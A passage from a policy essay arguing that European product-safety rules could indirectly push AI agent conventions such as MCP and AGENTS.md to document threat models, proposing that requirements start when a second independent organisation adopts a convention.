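The Act may still put pressure on conventions indirectly. Manufacturers have to take care that outside components, including open-source ones, don't compromise their product, and they have to tell users about foreseeable circumstances that could lead to significant risks. Each company that builds MCP's libraries into its agent will therefore have to work out what MCP does and doesn't protect against. These companies could avoid repeating each other's work by asking MCP's maintainers to write this down once.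 But manufacturers give their assessments to the authorities on request, not to the public, so outsiders won't learn much about the convention from them.

### A format that nobody approves

For a format like AGENTS.md, which spread without anybody's approval, a requirement has to apply to some other decision.

Joining a foundation is one such decision, but AGENTS.md joined only after other companies' agents had begun to read it. A vendor's decision to make its agent load the file automatically comes earlier and matters more, because the agent then treats the file's text as commands. From December 2027, desktop coding agents supplied to European customers will need a risk assessment that covers foreseeable use, and opening a stranger's project is clearly foreseeable. The law would therefore apply to AGENTS.md indirectly, through the products that read it.

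It is harder to say how popular a convention should be before a rule applies. Download counts are easy to collect but misleading. Applying the rule from the first day would burden thousands of experiments that nobody will adopt, but waiting for wide use would be a mistake, because by then changing the design breaks other people's products.

The requirement could sensibly begin when a second, independent organisation starts to support the convention. Until then, its creator can fix a mistake alone, but afterwards a fix takes agreement between organisations, and people at the second one have to rely on design decisions they had no part in. AAIF already has a similar written condition for its Growth stage, which requires production use by two unaffiliated organisations. The foundation could ask for a page of threats and non-goals at Sandbox, a full table at Growth and an outside review at Impact.

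For conventions outside any foundation, the second organisation to adopt one could ask the creator for a threat model before shipping support for it. The organisation's engineers have to decide whether to trust the format anyway, and the creator wants their support, so it has a good reason to write one. If the organisation ships first, as the companies that adopted AGENTS.md did, the next company has less leverage.
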